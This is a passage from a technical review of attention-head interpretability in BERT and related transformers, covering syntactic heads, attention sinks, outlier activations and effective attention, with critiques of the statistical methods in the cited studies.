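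They tested the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have 384 heads each, on English text annotated with Universal Dependencies, a cross-language annotation scheme. Their results on single relations resemble those of Clark and colleagues. In the uncased BERT, the best head for object links found 86.4% of the links between objects and verbs, while always picking the word at the best fixed distance found 40.5%. The best head for adjective links found 84.0%, against 78.7% for the best fixed distance. RoBERTa's best heads found 69.3% of object links and 79.3% of adjective links. In a BERT with random weights, the best head found only 12.9% of object links.

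The spanning trees were barely better than a tree that links each word to its neighbor. Even this small advantage may be inflated, because Htut and colleagues gave the tree-building algorithm, but not the baseline, the correct main word of each sentence. They concluded that BERT has specialist heads but no single head that parses whole sentences.

The two studies agree where they measured the same thing, since the best single head in Clark and colleagues' study also found few of the parents overall. A spanning tree needs a link for every word, so a tree built from a head that reliably connects objects to their verbs must also use that head's weights for the other words, where they may not be useful. The score of 77 came from a trained probe that combined many specialized heads.

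Later work softened the negative result. Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, studied a multilingual BERT in 18 languages. They recovered whole trees from single heads with above-baseline accuracy, and found that the same head often tracked a relation in several languages. The labels may also be a poor fit. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, found that the relations in BERT's heads often don't match the scheme's labels one-to-one. Some are narrower than a label and others are broader, as head 4-10 seems to be.

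### Classes of attention map

Labels can also come from the shape of an attention map, with no parse at all. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted maps into five classes by eye:

- vertical, where most tokens attend to the same few tokens, mainly [CLS] and [SEP];
- diagonal, where tokens attend to the previous or next token;
- vertical and diagonal together;
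- block, where tokens attend within their own segment of a two-segment input;
- heterogeneous, which covers everything else.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps from BERT models fine-tuned for particular tasks, then trained an image classifier to label the rest. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 on the labelled maps. Depending on the task, it put between 32% and 61% of maps in the heterogeneous class. They considered this an upper bound on the share of heads that could hold linguistic structure beyond adjacency and special tokens.

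A heterogeneous attention map, meaning one that fits none of the simpler patterns, is weak evidence that a head has a linguistic function. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) applied an existing classifier of attention maps to the heads that tended to survive when BERT was pruned. Survival had almost no correlation (0.015) with having a heterogeneous map, and many of the surviving heads were diagonal.

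The shape of an attention pattern also depends on treating each hidden state as if it were the word at its position. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) measured how much each input token contributed to a head's result, instead of how much attention its position received. The vertical and diagonal patterns largely faded, because the hidden states at those positions already contained information from other positions. Nearby tokens still tended to contribute most. The block pattern persisted only up to layer 4.

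### Clustering heads without labels

Clustering groups similar heads without predefined categories, although the choice of measurements still affects the result. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) described each of BERT-large's 384 heads by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 texts. Four measure attention to [CLS], [SEP], commas and periods, one measures attention from a token to itself, and the other 16 measure attention to other tokens at increasing distances. They then grouped the heads with K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centers.

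The heads fell into four clusters. Dense heads (26%) spread their attention over long distances, diagonal heads attend to nearby tokens, and vertical heads (13%) attend to special tokens and punctuation. The largest cluster (34%) mixes the dense and vertical patterns. The paper lists the diagonal share as 25.56%, which isn't a whole number of heads and is probably a misprint for 26.56%. That would be 102 heads, bringing the total across the four clusters to exactly 384.

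When Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering on random halves of the data, about 95% of heads stayed in the same cluster. The assignments are therefore reliable, but four isn't necessarily the natural number of types. Three or five clusters were also stable, and the researchers preferred four because they could interpret those clusters. The distance measure also ignores direction, so it doesn't distinguish a head that attends to the previous token from one that attends to the next.

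Clark and colleagues compared heads directly, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention weights. For two sets of weights $p$ and $q$ with average $m$, it is

$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two heads' attention weights for a token is 0 when the weights are identical and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when they don't overlap. Clark and colleagues summed the divergences over all tokens in their data and plotted the heads in two dimensions so that similar heads lay close together. Heads with similar behavior formed clusters, and heads in the same layer were often near one another.

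This measure treats a previous-token head and a next-token head as completely different, whereas the 21 numbers make them look alike. But it can understate the difference between heads that attend mostly to special tokens. If two heads both give [SEP] 90% of their attention and split the other 10% among words they don't have in common, their divergence is 0.07, a tenth of the maximum. They would be close together on the map even if one linked objects to verbs and the other linked pronouns to names.

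### One score for every role

By 2020, researchers were using a different test for each kind of head. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, proposed a single score for all of them. For each role and each token, they define a sieve, the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The sieve for a local head contains the tokens within two positions, including the token itself. The sieve for a direct-object head contains the syntactically related word. The sieve bias is the average weight inside the sieve divided by the average weight over the whole input:

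$$\beta = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij} \,/\, |S|}{\sum_{j \in I} a_{ij} \,/\, |I|} = \frac{|I|}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

$|S|$ is the number of tokens in the sieve, and $|I|$ is the number in the input. The second form follows because the weights from a token sum to 1. A head that attends evenly to all tokens scores 1. In the tulip example, if we count each merged word as one token, the score from "tulips" to its verb is 6 × 0.35 = 2.1.

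A head has a role if its mean score over many inputs is convincingly above a threshold of 3. Pande and colleagues chose 3 as the first whole number above the average of all scores, which was about 2.8. With $N$ = 1,000 inputs, they computed

$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - 3}{s / \sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the mean score and $s$ its standard deviation across inputs. The head gets the role if a result this high would have a probability below 5% when the true mean is 3, which requires a $z$ above 1.64. They tested each role separately, so a head could have several.

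They applied the test to a BERT-base model they trained themselves and then adapted to four tasks. On average, 73% of heads attended to special tokens by this standard, and only 9% had no role. Between 42% and 89% of syntactic heads, depending on the task, were also local. When they split the roles more finely, into nine, one head in layer 7 had eight of them. Heads with many roles were most common in the middle layers for three of the tasks, and in earlier layers for the fourth.

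Some of this overlap comes from how the score is defined, because it compares a head's attention with attention spread evenly over all tokens, rather than with attention to a token at a fixed distance. In the Wall Street Journal data, the word after a subject is its verb 45.5% of the time. A head that gave all its attention to the next token would therefore average a subject score of about 18 in a 40-token input. That is six times the threshold, so the head would count as a subject head even though it treats subjects like any other word.

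The share of attention needed to pass the threshold also differs between roles. In a 128-token input, a relation with one target passes if the target gets more than 2.3% of the attention, while a local head in a 20-token input needs 75% on nearby tokens. Block heads shouldn't be able to pass at all, because in an input with two segments, a head whose tokens attend only within their own segment has an average score of about 2, however the tokens are divided. Pande and colleagues nevertheless report many block heads. They may have compared the sieve with the tokens outside it, as in their verbal description of the threshold, rather than with the whole input, as in their formula.

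### Averages that hide what a head usually does

Pande and colleagues introduced the test because a few extreme inputs can inflate an average. They show one head that has a mean score of at least 3 but fails the test because its scores vary so much. Such cases are rare with 1,000 inputs. Only 1.8% of the tests gave a probability between 5% and 95%, so comparing the mean with 3 would have given nearly all heads the same roles.

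A head can also pass a test of the mean for a role it seldom performs. Suppose a head scores 0.5 on 900 inputs and 40 on the other 100. Its mean is 4.45 and its standard deviation about 11.8, so $z$ is about 3.9 and the head passes, though it avoids the tokens in question on nine inputs out of ten. The test can also miss a head that acts strongly on only one input in a hundred, for example when a text contains a date, because its average may be close to 1. Reporting the median and the share of inputs above the threshold would reveal both errors.

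### The best of many heads

Picking the best of 144 heads inflates its measured accuracy, even if no head is better than the others. Suppose every head were right 40% of the time on some relation, with independent errors. If researchers tested both directions on 100 examples, the best result would be about 54%. With 10,000 examples, it would be about 41%. Choosing the head on one half of the data and reporting its accuracy on the other half removes this bias.

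Comparisons of the best head's accuracy are least reliable for rare relations. Htut and colleagues found that training BERT further on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, raised the best head's accuracy on clausal subjects from 48.1% to 63.0%. (In "What she said surprised us", the subject is a clause.) All seven accuracies they report for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that they tested only 27 examples. If so, the improvement is four more correct examples. The best of 384 heads was also chosen separately for each model.

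Kovaleva and colleagues used 473 sentences from FrameNet, a database of the roles that words play in a situation, to look for heads that link a word like "agitated" to the person it describes. They sensibly left out sentences in which the linked words were adjacent. Two of the 144 heads had average weights of about 0.2, above the 99th percentile for all heads. But two of any 144 different values lie above the 99th percentile as it is usually calculated, so this comparison would have picked out two heads whatever they did. Comparing linked words with unlinked words at the same distance would have been a better test.

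When Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads linking verbs to their subjects, the candidates they found were diagonal heads, which attend mainly to the previous or next token. Because subjects and verbs are often adjacent in English, these heads may be tracking position rather than syntax. They suggested testing languages with verb-final or free word order, where the two explanations are easier to separate. In English, researchers can partly separate them by scoring heads only on cases where the best fixed distance picks the wrong word.

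### Labels that fit only part of a head

The 86.8% accuracy for head 8-10 is measured only on direct objects. If one word in 20 is a direct object, the label "direct-object head" describes the head's attention from only 5% of words. Clark and colleagues noticed that words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP] in this head, but the accuracy would be the same if those words attended strongly to something unrelated to objects.

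The score measures how often an object attends to its verb. Interpreting a strong link in this head requires the reverse figure, which is how often such links connect an object to its verb. A head could do perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second. To estimate the second, one can sample the head's strongest weights across a text, regardless of which words they connect, and count how many fit the label.

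### Tracking labels through training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base from scratch and tracked its syntactic heads. They picked the best head for each relation and pooled the results, so their score isn't directly comparable with the scores for the trained probe or the best single head. All three are called unlabeled attachment score. Their score rose abruptly during a short period of training when the loss also fell steeply. The average attention weight on the correct word rose abruptly too, so the jump doesn't come from counting only the most-attended word.

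Accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones improved soon after the syntactic attention pattern appeared, and suppressing the pattern during training prevented that improvement. But among 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in random seed, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the score for this pattern and either grammatical accuracy or loss.

In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained a BERT with four layers of eight heads on different amounts of text, from 1,000 to 60,000 passages. Attention to syntactic relations appeared abruptly once there was enough text, and the amount needed was about the same for determiners, noun compounds, subjects and prepositions. They interpret this as a sign that the model learns these relations together. However, a head that had only learned to attend to the next word would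 also raise the scores for several of these relations at once. Comparing the scores at each training set size with a baseline that always attends to a word a fixed distance away would help to separate the two explanations.

### Writing a program for each head

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced fixed labels with code. They recorded each head's attention on short children's stories and gave a summary of the strongest weights to a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a Python program to predict the head's full attention map from the text alone. The program could use standard tools for parsing and tagging words. The language model revised each program once, based on the program's best and worst predictions. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total.

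They score a program by its overlap with the real map:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(a_{ij}, \hat a_{ij})}$$

where $\hat a_{ij}$ is the predicted weight. Since each word's weights sum to 1, an overlap of 70% means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place. This is much stricter than label matching. In the tulip example, a program that sends each word to its parent, and the main verb to itself, has an overlap of only 9% for the four words, although the head got every parent right. A program that sends every word to [SEP] has an overlap of 36%.

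On decoder models, the median overlap was as high as 70%. The averages are less certain because the paper's main text gives 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama, while its appendix gives 61% and 67%. For 96% of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, a program written for another head fit better than the one written for that head. Many decoder heads attend mainly to the first token, which a simple program can capture, so a high overlap doesn't always mean that a program has explained something interesting.

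Hayes and colleagues then put the programs into the decoders in place of the real attention weights. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised it by as little as 16% on average. With programs of the wrong type, replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads raised it by more than 1,000%. But the researchers replaced the best-fitting heads first, so the 16% applies only to the quarter that the programs fit best. In TinyLlama, removing those heads did about as little damage as replacing them.

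The programs fit BERT-base worst of the four models. Most of its heads had low overlap with the programs, and the scattered good matches were mainly with positional and linguistic ones. Hayes and colleagues suggest that predicting masked words from the context on both sides produces more complex attention. BERT's heads can also attend to later tokens, which alone would make their attention maps harder to predict. The perplexity results cover only the decoders, so they don't show whether a program could replace a BERT head.

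### Rules about a head's output

A program for an attention map describes where a head attends but not what it passes on. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules that cover both. They broke down the output of each head in GPT-2 small into features from a learned dictionary, then looked for combinations of earlier features that switch each output feature on or off. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. A third type of rule depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

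About 100 promoting rules described most features well, though less so in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that didn't activate it at all. More than a quarter of first-layer features also had suppressing rules. Label matching would miss these because it checks one pair of words at a time, so it can't detect when a third word changes the result.

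Friedman and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small, a decoder. In BERT, the rules would have to allow the two words to come in either order. [SEP] would also need its own rules, since many heads attend to it when no other token fits.

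## What a head adds to each token's representation

In the worked example of a single head, the token with the most attention had a short value vector, so it contributed less than another token. In BERT, a token can receive most of the attention and contribute almost nothing.

### Weight times vector

Write $W_O$ for a head's slice of the output projection. Applying it to each value vector separately splits what the head adds to token $i$ into one term for each attended token:

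$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring token $j$'s contribution by the length (norm) of its term, $\|a_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, which is the attention weight times the length of the transformed value vector.

The table takes the weights from "she" in the invented head for "She watered the tulips" and adds made-up lengths.

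| Attended token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| watered | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| [CLS] | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| she | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |
| tulips | 0.03 | 4 | 0.12 |
| the | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

[SEP] gets more than seven times as much attention as "watered", but "watered" contributes more.

The length of $f(x)$ is a better measure than the length of the value vector. As with queries and keys, an invertible change of coordinates can lengthen or shorten the value vectors without changing $f(x)$.

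Lengths don't account for direction, however. If two tokens each get half the attention and their transformed vectors are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contributes a vector of length 1.5, but the two cancel and the head adds nothing. The lengths also depend on where the value bias is included. The attention weights from a token sum to 1, so the head adds $b_V W_O$ in full to every token's output, wherever the token attends. Moving this vector into the layer's output bias would leave BERT's computation unchanged but change the length of every $f(x)$, so a short transformed vector could become a long one.

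Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In the average head, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x)$ was 22% of its mean. The most variable head, in layer 2, had lengths from 0.96 to 12.66. Attention weights vary far more than 22%, so the two rankings should mostly agree for ordinary words. The measure matters most for special tokens, punctuation and very common words. More common words tend to have shorter transformed vectors. The rank correlation between length and frequency rank was 0.75, and still 0.69 without special tokens, periods and commas. For attention weights, the correlation with frequency rank was only 0.06.

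A test on a German-to-English translation model gives some support for using the lengths of contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues used the model's attention to guess which German word each English word translates, then compared the guesses with human annotations. In the layer that worked best, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with contribution lengths.

### Attention to [SEP] as inaction

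The most striking use of the measure concerns [SEP]. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to [SEP]. Most of their inputs had 128 tokens, including two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would give [SEP] only 1/64 of the total.

Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function doesn't apply, as head 8-10 does for most words that aren't nouns. They called this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. They also considered whether [SEP] might collect information about its segment for other tokens to read. If so, the [SEP] tokens should attend broadly over the text, but these tokens gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

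Their main evidence was the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight, which shows how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes heavy, these gradients are very small for [SEP]. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to what the head adds to token $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

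A small gradient can mean that $f(x_j)$ has a small norm, that it points in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction, or that the loss is insensitive to this head at this token.

Clark and colleagues took this to mean that the weight on [SEP] barely matters, which goes a little too far because the weights must sum to 1. Moving a small amount of weight $\delta$ from [SEP] to token $k$ changes the loss by about

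$$\delta\, g_i \cdot \left(f(x_k) - f(x_{\text{SEP}})\right)$$

If the vector for [SEP] is close to zero, moving weight from [SEP] to token $k$ changes the head's output by almost exactly the added contribution of token $k$. In the example, moving 0.30 of the weight from [SEP] to "tulips" would raise the contribution of "tulips" from 0.12 to 1.32. The weight on [SEP] therefore matters even if its vector adds little to the output, because it leaves less weight for other tokens.

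The vector lengths help to choose among the explanations for the small gradients. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP], [CLS], periods and commas contribute little despite their high attention weights. The rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

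These correlations pool all 144 heads. Within one head and one text, a [SEP] token's transformed vector is the same whichever token attends to it, and only the attention weight varies. The −0.69 correlation must therefore come mostly from differences between heads. Heads that send more attention to [SEP] have shorter transformed vectors for it.

A simple inequality, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses to explain similar behavior in another kind of language model, shows why this amounts to inaction:

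$$\|o_i\| \le \sum_j a_{ij}\, \|v_j\|$$

If a head gives 90% of its attention to a token whose vector has length 0.5, and the rest to tokens whose vectors have length 4, its output can't be longer than 0.85. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues prove the converse in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026). If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token and its output is still tiny, that token's vector must be short, because the other tokens get too little weight to cancel a long one.

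### Outlier activations

Softmax makes it awkward for a head to add nothing to a token's representation. For [SEP] to get 95% of the attention in a 128-token input, with the rest spread evenly, its score must be about 7.8 higher than each other token's score. For 99.9%, the gap must be about 11.8, and no finite gap is enough for 100%.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) connect this to a practical problem in *Quantizable Transformers*. Engineers often store a network's numbers in 8 bits to save memory and energy, but a few of BERT's activations are so large that they leave too little precision for the rest. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI, Bondarenko and colleagues recorded every feed-forward network output in layers 10 and 11 that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. These outliers occurred in only a few of the 768 components, and more than 97% were at [SEP],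 periods and commas.

They then examined head 3, which gave almost all its attention to these same tokens, where its value vectors were small. For some texts, it gave part of its attention to other tokens and so updated only some of the hidden states. They chose this head because component 180, which has the most outliers, falls in the third block of 64. This reasoning is mistaken because every head's matrices take all 768 components as input, but the pattern they found doesn't depend on it.

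Their explanation is that training keeps widening the score gap because softmax never reaches zero. Layer normalization shrinks large values, so the previous feed-forward network has to produce huge ones to keep the gap wide.

This predicts that the outliers should shrink if heads have an easier way to output nothing. Bondarenko and colleagues tested the prediction by training BERT from scratch with two changes, one at a time. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at zero:

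$$\text{clip}(1.03\, a_{ij} - 0.03,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would then output nothing. The second change multiplies each head's output at each token by a learned gate between 0 and 1.

| Version of BERT | Largest activation | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
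| Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| Gated attention | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |

Clipping only at 1, so that weights could reach 1 but not 0, left the outliers about as large as before. This is good evidence that the outliers arise because heads need weights near zero, but weaker evidence about any particular head in the published BERT, since the same patterns appeared in different heads when training started from different random weights. In OPT, a decoder, gating worked but clipping did not, and Bondarenko and colleagues couldn't explain why.

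*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) notes that earlier studies traced BERT's outliers mainly to the learned parameters of layer normalization, and argues that transformers also use outliers to rescale their activations. One huge component increases the standard deviation that normalization divides by, which makes all the other components smaller. This is compatible with a head doing nothing at [SEP], but it means that a large activation there isn't by itself a sign of inaction. In large language models, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), large feed-forward weights in early layers produce the outliers, which line up the queries and keys and so attract attention.

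### When the shared vector is not zero

An attention sink is a token that receives heavy attention from many others. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds in image encoders, which attend in both directions as BERT does. In one large model, DINOv2-G, the two kinds had similar attention maps but value vectors of different lengths. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had vectors of ordinary length, so every token that attended to them received nearly the same substantial update.

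Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the last layer. For the first kind, zeroing the value vector made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value or removing the attention to the sink was disruptive. This matches the derivation above, in which the head can do without the sink's value vector but not the attention weight on it. For the second kind, zeroing the value vector was also disruptive. Replacing it with the sink vector from another image had a much smaller effect, so these heads seem to add much the same vector whatever the image.

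A vector that a head adds to every token on every input works like a bias, which is why the arbitrary value bias in BERT matters for interpretation. A head that attends only to [SEP] transfers no information about the text if the vector there is fixed, even if it is not zero. To test whether a BERT head is inactive, one could therefore check whether the vector at [SEP] stays the same across texts, as well as whether it is short.

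Even a fixed vector can carry information if tokens receive different amounts of it. A token with a match gives [SEP] less weight than a token without one, and later layers could use the difference. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, describe such a mechanism in large language models, where tokens attending to the same sink receive a common "tag" and cluster together. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vectors of first-token sinks were typically 5% to 30% of the usual length but pointed slightly away from the other value vectors. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that in models combining text with other media, the sink's small vector acts as a shared bias and isn't redundant.

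In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) propose that attention sinks are reference points against which a model positions its other tokens, not a quirk of the architecture. In encoders such as BERT, they say, the main reference point shifts from the first token in early layers to the last token in deeper ones. Part of their evidence is a score based on the cosine between a special token's value vector and the change in other tokens. In XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, the score was 0.73 in the first layer, 0.98 in a middle layer and 0.93 in the last.

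A head that adds almost nothing would also produce a high cosine. If [SEP] gets 97% of the attention weight and has a vector of length 0.5, and the other 3% goes to a perpendicular vector of length 4, the cosine between the output and the [SEP] vector is 0.97. The output's length is 0.50, an eighth of what full attention to the other vector would give. Ruscio and colleagues' score leaves out length, so they would need to show that the shared direction affects later computation.

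### Different weights, same output

It may be impossible to recover a token's attention weight from the head's output, even when the token's value vector has a large norm. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when an input has more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output.

If four tokens have the two-dimensional value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the attention weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give the output (0.2, 0.2), and so do the weights 0.25, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.25. The first token gets the most attention in the first set of weights, and the second token does in the second set.

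A BERT head's output for a token has 64 components, so keeping it unchanged imposes 64 conditions on the token's attention weights, which must also sum to 1. An input of $n$ tokens therefore leaves at least $n - 65$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the output, or at least 63 for 128 tokens. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change in any of these ways keeps them positive.

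Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. Sets of weights that produce the same output have the same effective attention, which in the example is 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 for both sets. Its values can be negative and needn't sum to 1, so they can't be read as proportions.

On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, effective attention diverged further from the ordinary weights as the text got longer. The peaks at [SEP] in the middle layers and at punctuation in the last layers disappeared. This is consistent with these tokens' short value vectors, because changing the weight on a vector close to zero barely affects the output. However, Kobayashi and colleagues point out that effective attention only removes what cancels. In a text of 50 tokens, where nothing cancels exactly, a [SEP] vector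 of length 0.001 would keep its full weight.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) compared the two kinds of attention in BERT models fine-tuned on five tasks. On RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, the share of vertical attention maps fell from 27.9% to 11.5%, and the share of block maps rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. [SEP] lost its dominance in most tasks, but [CLS] did not. Kobayashi and colleagues, by contrast, found that [CLS] contributed little. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, since it trains BERT to use [CLS] for the task. Work from 2026 suggests that [CLS] may also be inactive in earlier layers.

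Sun and Marasović's results may partly reflect padding, the filler tokens that bring short inputs up to a fixed length. Texts in MRPC, one of the datasets they used, average only 58 tokens, according to Brunner and colleagues. At that length, effective and ordinary attention should usually be identical. Sun and Marasović state their condition in terms of the maximum input length, 128, which suggests that they counted padding. If so, much of the weight they removed could be exchanged only for weight on padding, which BERT doesn't allow.

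Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, tried to repair effective attention by also requiring the weights to sum to 1. Their version gives 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 in the example, which is easier to read. Its weights can still be negative, although they claim to prove otherwise. If three tokens have the one-dimensional values 1, −1 and 0 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33.

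A more basic objection is that a head may not be able to produce the alternative weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that the weights come from queries and keys with only 64 components, which limits the patterns a head can make. They conclude that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but still not unique.

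The limit is especially tight if the keys are fixed. Only the 64 numbers in a token's query can then vary, while 64 components of the output must stay the same, so in general the query cannot change gradually. Most of the alternatives therefore require different keys.

The attention weights are part of how BERT computes its output for a text, but a head's output alone can't confirm them. Later layers receive only that output, so a difference in weights between two heads, or between two versions of a model, may have no effect on them. Such differences generally can't cancel out exactly on inputs of up to 65 tokens, so comparing short and long texts is an easy way to check whether cancellation affects a result.

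### Comparing the outputs of different tokens

Another way around these problems is to leave the weights aside and study only the outputs. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, did this for BERT-base with inputs of 128 tokens. They took the 64-component output that a head produces for each token and computed the dot product of every pair:

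$$C_{ij} = o_i \cdot o_j$$

The result is a 128-by-128 table they call the context similarity matrix. They set its diagonal to zero because a token's similarity with itself isn't informative. They didn't rescale the outputs to a common length, so a dot product can be high merely because the vectors are long.

In the last layer, nearly every head's attention map had a few strong columns, mostly at periods and commas. Halevi and colleagues used these columns to divide the similarity matrix into blocks. They normalized the attention map by its largest value, added up each column and marked the columns above a threshold of 0.3. In a sample of 2,000 texts from one head, most column sums were below 0.1 and there was a wide gap between 0.1 and 0.6, so the exact threshold makes little difference. Drawing the marked columns on both axes produces blocks that roughly follow sentences and clauses. The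 highest similarities usually fell in blocks along the diagonal, which compare tokens from the same stretch of text.

They then collected pairs of tokens with high similarity, using 20,000 texts to study the distances between them. The heads of the last layer differed in several ways:

- Head 8 linked repeated tokens across the whole text. In a passage about airport policing, it paired occurrences of "airport" up to 108 positions apart.
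- The other heads leaned towards shorter distances, and their average distance was below 50 tokens. In the same passage, head 5 paired "police" with "policing" and "deployed" with "switched", while head 7 paired "civilian" with "government".
- More than a third of the high-similarity pairs were within one sentence. Halevi and colleagues treat a third as the level expected by chance, because a text of 128 tokens contains three or four sentences.
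- In each text, most of a head's strongest pairs included one particular token, and different heads tended to center on different tokens.

The pattern also changed with depth. In early layers, high similarities appeared across the whole matrix, almost regardless of the distance between tokens. In the middle layers, they lay close to the diagonal, between tokens only a few positions apart. In the last layers, they spread out again to cover whole sentences. Halevi and colleagues interpret this as BERT gradually building up syntactic context.

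### What else makes two outputs similar

The 0.3 threshold applies to the attention columns. The paper gives no cut-off for what counts as a high dot product, although every statistic about pairs depends on it.

Expanding a dot product shows what it can mean:

$$o_i \cdot o_j = \sum_k \sum_l a_{ik}\, a_{jl}\, (v_k \cdot v_l)$$

The sum compares everything token $i$ attends to with everything token $j$ attends to, whether or not the two tokens attend to each other. Head 8 might therefore give two occurrences of "airport" similar outputs because both attend to the same third word, in which case it would not be a matching head. Repeated words also start with similar hidden states and so have similar queries, which makes their outputs more similar in many heads. Halevi and colleagues partly account for this by comparing heads with one another.

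If two tokens both attend almost entirely to [SEP], its value vector dominates both outputs. Suppose "war" and "government" each put 95% of their attention on [SEP] and 5% on themselves. Let their value vectors be opposites, (0, 3) and (0, −3), and let [SEP] have (2, 0). The outputs are then (1.9, 0.15) and (1.9, −0.15), with a dot product of 3.59 and a cosine of 0.99, so they are nearly equal regardless of what the two words mean.

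If the value vector of [SEP] is (0.2, 0) instead, the outputs are just as close together, but their dot product is only 0.01, so the unnormalized measure would ignore the pair. Attention to a common sink can therefore create many strong similarities or none, depending on the length of the sink's value vector. It probably creates none in much of BERT, because Kobayashi and colleagues found short vectors for [SEP] and also for periods and commas, which attract the attention in the last layer. But their figures are averages over heads, so they may not apply to head 8 or any other single head.

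Long output vectors could also explain why each head centers on one token. If one output has length 10 and the others have length 3, a pair that includes the long one has a dot product of 9 at a cosine of only 0.3, while a pair of the others would need a cosine of 1 to match it. The long vector would therefore appear in most of the strongest pairs. Different heads would also be likely to center on different tokens by chance, since 12 random draws from 128 positions would give about 11.5 different positions on average.

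The distances also need to be compared with chance. Two positions chosen at random from 128 are 43 apart on average, so an average below 50 doesn't show a preference for nearby tokens. The histograms do show one, since they peak at short distances. Head 8's average of 50 or more is higher than chance. Scattered repetitions of a word wouldn't produce that by themselves, but pairs that include a token near one end of the text, such as [CLS] or [SEP], might.

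The baseline of one third for pairs in the same sentence is rough. It would be right for three sentences of equal length, but four equal sentences would give 25%, and one very long sentence would raise the figure well above a third. In the airport passage, whose sentences range from 20 to 50 tokens with a fragment at the end, two random tokens share a sentence about 26% of the time. The distance between tokens matters more. If sentences are 40 tokens long, tokens 5 positions apart share a sentence 87.5% of the time, so any head that links nearby tokens will appear to be sensitive to sentence boundaries. Comparing equally distant pairs within and across sentences would separate the effect of distance from the effect of boundaries.

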